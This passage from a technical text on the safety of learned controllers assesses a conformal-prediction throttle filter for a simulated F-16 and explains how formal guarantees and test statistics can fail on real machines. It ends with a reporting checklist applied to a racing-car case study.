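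In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) connected a monitor to a policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The aircraft had to stay within a given percentage of its target speed during the last seconds of a one-minute run. At each step, their filter predicts the next speed and adds an error margin from conformal prediction. If any throttle setting keeps the worst predicted case within the limits, the filter chooses one that does. They compared the filtered policy with the unfiltered one and with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change.

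The hardest test changed the aerodynamic model, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed during the run. It also tightened the permitted error from 5% to 2%.

| Controller, hardest test | Successful runs | 95% interval | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 12 of 20 | 39–78% | 0.006 |
| With throttle-rate limit | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | 0.017 |
| With conformal filter | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 0.017 |

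The conformal filter's advantage over the policy alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over the simple limit could easily be. The two filters had the same average robustness, even though the simple limit failed five times and the conformal filter once. A few successes with wide margins can offset violations in an average.

The calibration doesn't support the strong probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam claim under changed conditions, because all the calibration runs took place under normal conditions. The error margin was also set to hold for only 70% of single-step predictions, while the filter looked six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six would stay within the margin only about 12% of the time. The filter may still be useful, but the evidence for that is the 19 successful runs.

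### How a guarantee can fail on the real machine

A proof or a bound can be correct and still not apply to the machine in use because its model is wrong, as with the racing car's LiDAR model and the ship proof that leaves out wind and waves. Formal verification can also expose errors in a simulator before anyone drives a car. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found that their case study's written specification of a motorway driving task was inconsistent with the simulator supplied for training the network. After trying to fix the inconsistencies, they still found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

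Operating conditions can also change after the test. In the quadcopter experiments of Curcio and colleagues, the linear controller had a mathematical certificate under its simplified model but failed on the real machine when they turned on a large fan. New tyres, a heavier load or a worn motor can have a similar effect. A satisfaction rate should therefore come with a description of the machine as tested, and the test should be repeated after a significant change.

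Finite test runs are weak evidence that a controller meets a requirement with no time limit. A robot that avoids collisions in 99% of one-minute runs has less than a 1% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a collision, if the minutes are independent. No finite number of runs can show whether a controller meets a requirement such as "always eventually recharge", and similarly, no fixed amount of data can guarantee a near-optimal policy for such formulas. A proof can cover unlimited time. For example, Prebet and colleagues proved that cars in a single lane never collide, however long the trip, with reaction time and braking force allowed to vary. The proof depends on their model of the cars, and it applies to a neural network controller only if the network's actions stay within the limits set by the proof.

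The evaluation may also rely on faulty sensors. When the racing car's LiDAR missed a wall, a monitor using the same LiDAR would have missed it too. If a contact sensor misses half of all collisions, 299 runs without a recorded collision show only that the true collision rate is below about 2%, not 1%. Tests should therefore use an independent measurement where possible, such as a motion-capture system or a person watching for contact. Even with accurate sensors, a test can miss a violation that occurs between samples unless the engineer adds a margin for it.

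### A reporting checklist

A claim that a controller satisfies its formula is much easier to judge when the study reports the eight items below. The last column gives them for the racing car with the reflective surfaces uncovered.

| Item | Why it matters | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | small changes in wording or timing can reverse a verdict | proof: always[0,7] wall distance ≥ 0.3 m; real runs: no contact with a wall |
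| Test distribution | easy starting states raise the rate | a corridor with right-angled turns, with its normal reflective surfaces |
| Runs and seeds | runs test a policy, while seeds test the training method | 10 runs for each of 12 networks, three for each algorithm and network size |
| Satisfaction rate with interval | a few runs leave a wide range of possible rates | 0 to 9 successes in 10, depending on the network; 9 in 10 has an interval of 60–98% |
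| Worst robustness | an average can hide violations and near misses | not reported |
| Interventions by any filter | frequent corrections mean that the policy alone may be unsafe | no filter |
| Hardware failures | they reveal errors that the simulator lacks | 44 crashes in 120 runs, mainly from missing LiDAR readings |
| Assumptions behind any proof | the proof applies only while they hold | correct LiDAR distances, constant throttle and no sideways slip |
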